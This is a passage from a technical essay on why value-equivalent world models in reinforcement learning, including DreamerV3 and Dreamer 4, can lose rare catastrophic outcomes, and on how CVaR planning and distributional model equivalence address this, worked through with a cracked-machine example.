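which turns a cost of 1,000,000 into 13.8. The reward head outputs probabilities for a row of bins that run from −20 to 20 on this scale, or about ±485 million in the original units. Its prediction is the average of the bins' original values, so a head with the correct probabilities would still report an expected cost of 100 for a cracked machine. However, the training loss depends only on the bin probabilities. Merging the machines would raise it by the same 0.000035 nats whether a failure cost 10 or 1,000,000. The reward head also reads a latent state that already shows the failure, so it gives the encoder little reason to record the mark beforehand.

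DreamerV3's actor responds to the size of the harm. It divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, which rare failures hardly affect, so an imagined failure still produces a very large penalty. But the world model has to generate failures at the right rate.

Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) predicts rewards up to eight steps ahead, so its reward head does have a use for the mark. But its policy update uses only the sign of the advantage, the amount by which an imagined return beats the critic's forecast. Suppose that the critic knows the true risk, nothing else about the machine is random, and half of all imagined steps have negative advantages for unrelated reasons. For a cracked machine, stopping and an uneventful cycle both count as positive, and only a failure counts as negative. A penalty with weight 0.3 keeps the policy close to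 the recorded behaviour. Training then lowers the log-odds of running a cracked machine by only

$$\frac{2e}{0.3} \approx 0.0007,$$

whether a failure costs 100,000 or 1,000,000. If the recorded operators usually ran cracked machines, the trained policy would too.

Smaller implementation choices can also hide the cost. Hansen and Wang limited the reward bins in their version of Dreamer 4 to the range from −10 to 10, which covers costs up to about 22,000. If a cost of 1,000,000 went into the last bin, the expected cost of running a cracked machine would appear to be 2.2 instead of 100. Stopping that machine at a cost of 1 would still look worthwhile. But stopping a machine that failed once in 100,000 cycles would not, even though the true expected cost of running it is 10.

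*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) chose some of its ranges to fit the values seen during training, so a catastrophe that had not yet occurred could lie outside them. Clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, a common practice for Atari games, would be worse, because a failure would then be penalized no more than a stopped cycle, and running every machine would look best.

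A reward head can also miss rare rewards. *DreamSmooth* (2023) found that DreamerV3's head missed most of the sparse rewards in Crafter, a survival game. Spreading each reward over neighbouring time steps improved the predictions for 15 of 19 achievements.

### Equal averages can hide unequal risks

Even when the cost is counted at full size, value equivalence preserves only averages. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that use such a model but care about bad outcomes as well as the average. They assume proper value equivalence, meaning the model gives the correct expected return for every policy. Earlier work had proved that this is enough for optimal planning when the aim is to maximise expected return.

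Their counterexample has one state and two actions. Action $a$ always earns 0, while action $b$ earns 1 or −1 with equal probability at every step. With a discount factor of 1/2, the total return from always choosing $b$ is spread evenly between −2 and 2. A model in which both actions always earn 0 is properly value-equivalent, because every policy has an expected return of 0 in both the model and the real environment.

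For returns, CVaR at level $\tau$ is the average over the lowest fraction $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the return that a fraction $u$ of outcomes fall below. Always choosing $b$ has a true CVaR of $-2(1-\tau)$, or −1.8 at the 10% level, and always choosing $a$ has a CVaR of 0. A cautious agent should choose $a$, but in the model it has no reason to prefer either action.

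The same problem arises in the machine example if a third kind of machine wastes material worth 100 in every cycle and never fails. Its expected cost equals that of a cracked machine, so a value-equivalent model can merge the two. But the average cost over the worst 0.01% of cycles is 100 for the wasteful machine and 1,000,000 for the cracked one.

Kastner and colleagues prove that planning in a value-equivalent model is guaranteed to be optimal only for risk measures that are increasing functions of the expected return. Suppose a risk measure ranks one return distribution above another with the same mean. In a one-step problem where each of two actions produces one of these distributions, a model that replaces each distribution with its mean is value-equivalent. But both actions look equally good in that model, so an agent that plans in it may choose the worse one.

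They also bound how bad the choice can be. For CVaR at level $\tau$, their proof constructs an environment and a value-equivalent model in which an agent can lose at least

$$(1-\tau)\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

from every starting state. The fraction is the largest return possible when no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$. At the 5% level, the loss is 95% of that maximum. This is a worst case, and an ordinary environment may be much kinder, but the guarantee gets weaker as the agent becomes more cautious.

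### Matching more of the return distribution

The direct fix is to require the model to reproduce the whole distribution of returns for every policy. Kastner and colleagues call this proper distribution equivalence and prove that, for any risk measure, a policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the real environment. But a distribution can contain unlimited detail, so they consider the requirement impractical for training.

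Their practical version matches chosen statistical functionals, which are numbers that summarise a distribution, such as its mean and variance. If the risk measure is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, planning in the model is again optimal. A model that matches the mean and variance therefore suits an agent that maximises the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Value equivalence is the special case that matches only the mean.

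But matching the mean and variance does not guarantee the correct CVaR. One cycle of a cracked machine has an average cost of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10,000, as does a gamble that costs 10,100 or gains 9,900 with equal probability. At the 0.01% level, the CVaR cost is 1,000,000 for the machine and 10,100 for the gamble.

In their first experiments, Kastner and colleagues used three small grid worlds in which an agent could fall off a cliff, fall through ice or enter risky squares. They trained one model by maximum likelihood, one on expected returns, and one on the first two moments of the returns, using 1,000 randomly chosen policies. They then planned for CVaR at the 50% level in each model and repeated the training 20 times. The two-moment model led to better results than the model trained on expected returns in all three worlds, even though two moments do not determine CVaR.

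They also tested option trading, where the agent decides when to exercise an option to buy a stock. The agent trained on simulated prices and traded on real prices of ten Dow Jones stocks from 2016 to 2019. After 10,000 interactions, adding the risk-aware model to an existing method improved the results at every CVaR level below about 80%, while adding a value-equivalent model gave poor results at the more cautious levels. The risk-aware model's advantage over a maximum-likelihood model grew when they increased the number of irrelevant inputs from two to six, which supports the idea that a loss focused on returns uses less capacity on irrelevant detail.

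The hazards in these tests were common. In the cliff world, the agent moved in a random direction on a third of its steps, and CVaR at the 50% level averages over the worst half of outcomes. The results support choosing the loss to suit the risk measure, but they don't show that the method would find a failure that occurs with probability 0.0001.

The practical loss for larger problems has another weakness at such low probabilities. Like the sampled value-aware loss, it compares the return statistics of one real next state with those of one state drawn from the model. By the same calculation, if the model draws the cracked machine's outcome at random, the loss is lowest when the model never draws a failure. This loss would also need a correction like that of Voelcker and colleagues.

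### A cautious planner cannot restore lost information

Making the planner more cautious without changing the world model can't account for a failure missing from the model, because the planner computes CVaR from the model's futures. If a failure has probability $p$ in the model and $p$ is below the level $\tau$, the CVaR cost of running for one cycle is $pC/\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ raises this cost only if $p$ is positive, since the cost is zero at every level when $p$ is zero.

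The table shows the decision when one machine in 1,000 is cracked and stopping costs 1.

| CVaR level $\tau$ | Merged model, any machine | Separate states, sound machine | Separate states, cracked machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average cost) | 0.1, run | 0, run | 100, stop |
| 0.01 | 10, stop | 0, run | 10,000, stop |
| 0.0001 | 1,000, stop | 0, run | 1,000,000, stop |

If an operator using the merged model is cautious enough to set the level below 0.1, the operator stops every machine instead of none, including 999 sound machines for every cracked one. No level makes the operator stop only the cracked machines.

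*RCSP* (2026), a robot navigation method, acknowledges this dependence on the model and makes no claim of safety when the model is wrong. It estimates CVaR by sorting sampled futures by risk and averaging the worst. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies CVaR to the cost of each step, which lets existing planners use it without other changes. Its error bound for an approximate belief about the current state contains a factor of one over the CVaR level, so a lower, more cautious level makes the guarantee more sensitive to errors in that belief. The paper also warns that the method can underestimate the risk of a whole trajectory when costs are strongly correlated over time.

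Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, tested how much planning can achieve with a model trained on squared error. In one task, an agent can take a short path over thin ice or a longer path around it. The model predicts the average of crossing safely and falling through, so it never predicts a fall. Giving the planner 20 to 22 times as many candidate plans raised success by 10 points on this task but made almost no difference on three other tasks.

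The CoLaP method keeps the world model frozen and adds a small network that turns each average prediction into several possible futures. It scores these futures by the expected time to reach the goal. On four tasks with irreversible hazards, sampling eight futures instead of using one prediction raised average success from 67.9% to 88.9% when both versions used this score. So a model that outputs only averages may still contain enough information to recover separate outcomes. However, these hazards typically caused failure half the time, and a failure with probability 0.0001 would almost never appear among eight sampled futures.

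The added network reads only the frozen model's prediction. If the encoder had represented the sound and cracked machines identically, the network would generate the same range of futures for both. The closest experiment to this case used a robot arm that could drop a cube into a hole. The world model's embedding barely changed when the cube moved, and a planner that used CVaR on sampled futures succeeded in 0% of trials. Policies trained directly on the same embeddings succeeded in 25% to 32.5%, so the embeddings may have kept some information about the cube, or copying the recorded arm movements may sometimes have been enough. Chowdhury and colleagues note that planning failed on this task even without the hazard.

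### Choosing the harm, the risk measure and the data

A loss based on returns requires someone to specify the harms before training. If the reward leaves out injuries to workers, a value-equivalent model can discard a mark that predicts them, and adding a penalty for injuries to the planner later would not restore the mark. Many recent value-aware agents also train the model to predict its own next latent state. This can preserve information that the reward does not need, but this loss again weights events by frequency.

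CoLaP doesn't need failures to be labelled because it learns which outcomes are irreversible. No recorded episode leads back out of the ice, so the learned travel time from there to the goal is very long. But the method counts every irreversible outcome only as the loss of the rest of the episode. In the paper's example, the short path takes 10 steps, the detour takes 20, and a fall uses up all 50 steps of the episode. The detour is worthwhile only if the probability of falling exceeds 25%, even if a fall would destroy the robot or kill someone.

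Developers also have to choose the risk measure before training. A model that matches the mean and variance of returns may be adequate for one operator but misleading for another who plans for the worst 0.01% of outcomes. Matching more statistics covers more risk measures, but each statistic has to be estimated from data. Kastner and colleagues also matched returns only for a random sample of policies, and the policy a cautious planner chooses may be unlike any of them.

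None of these losses reduces the number of failures needed to learn the risk. The standard deviation of a cracked machine's cost in one cycle is about 100 times its mean, so estimating the expected cost to within 10% takes about a million cycles, as does estimating the failure probability to within 10%. If failures also vary in severity, estimating the tail takes more cycles. If the log contains no failures, the sound and cracked machines have the same observed cost, and even a loss that matched the whole distribution of observed returns would not penalize the model for merging them.
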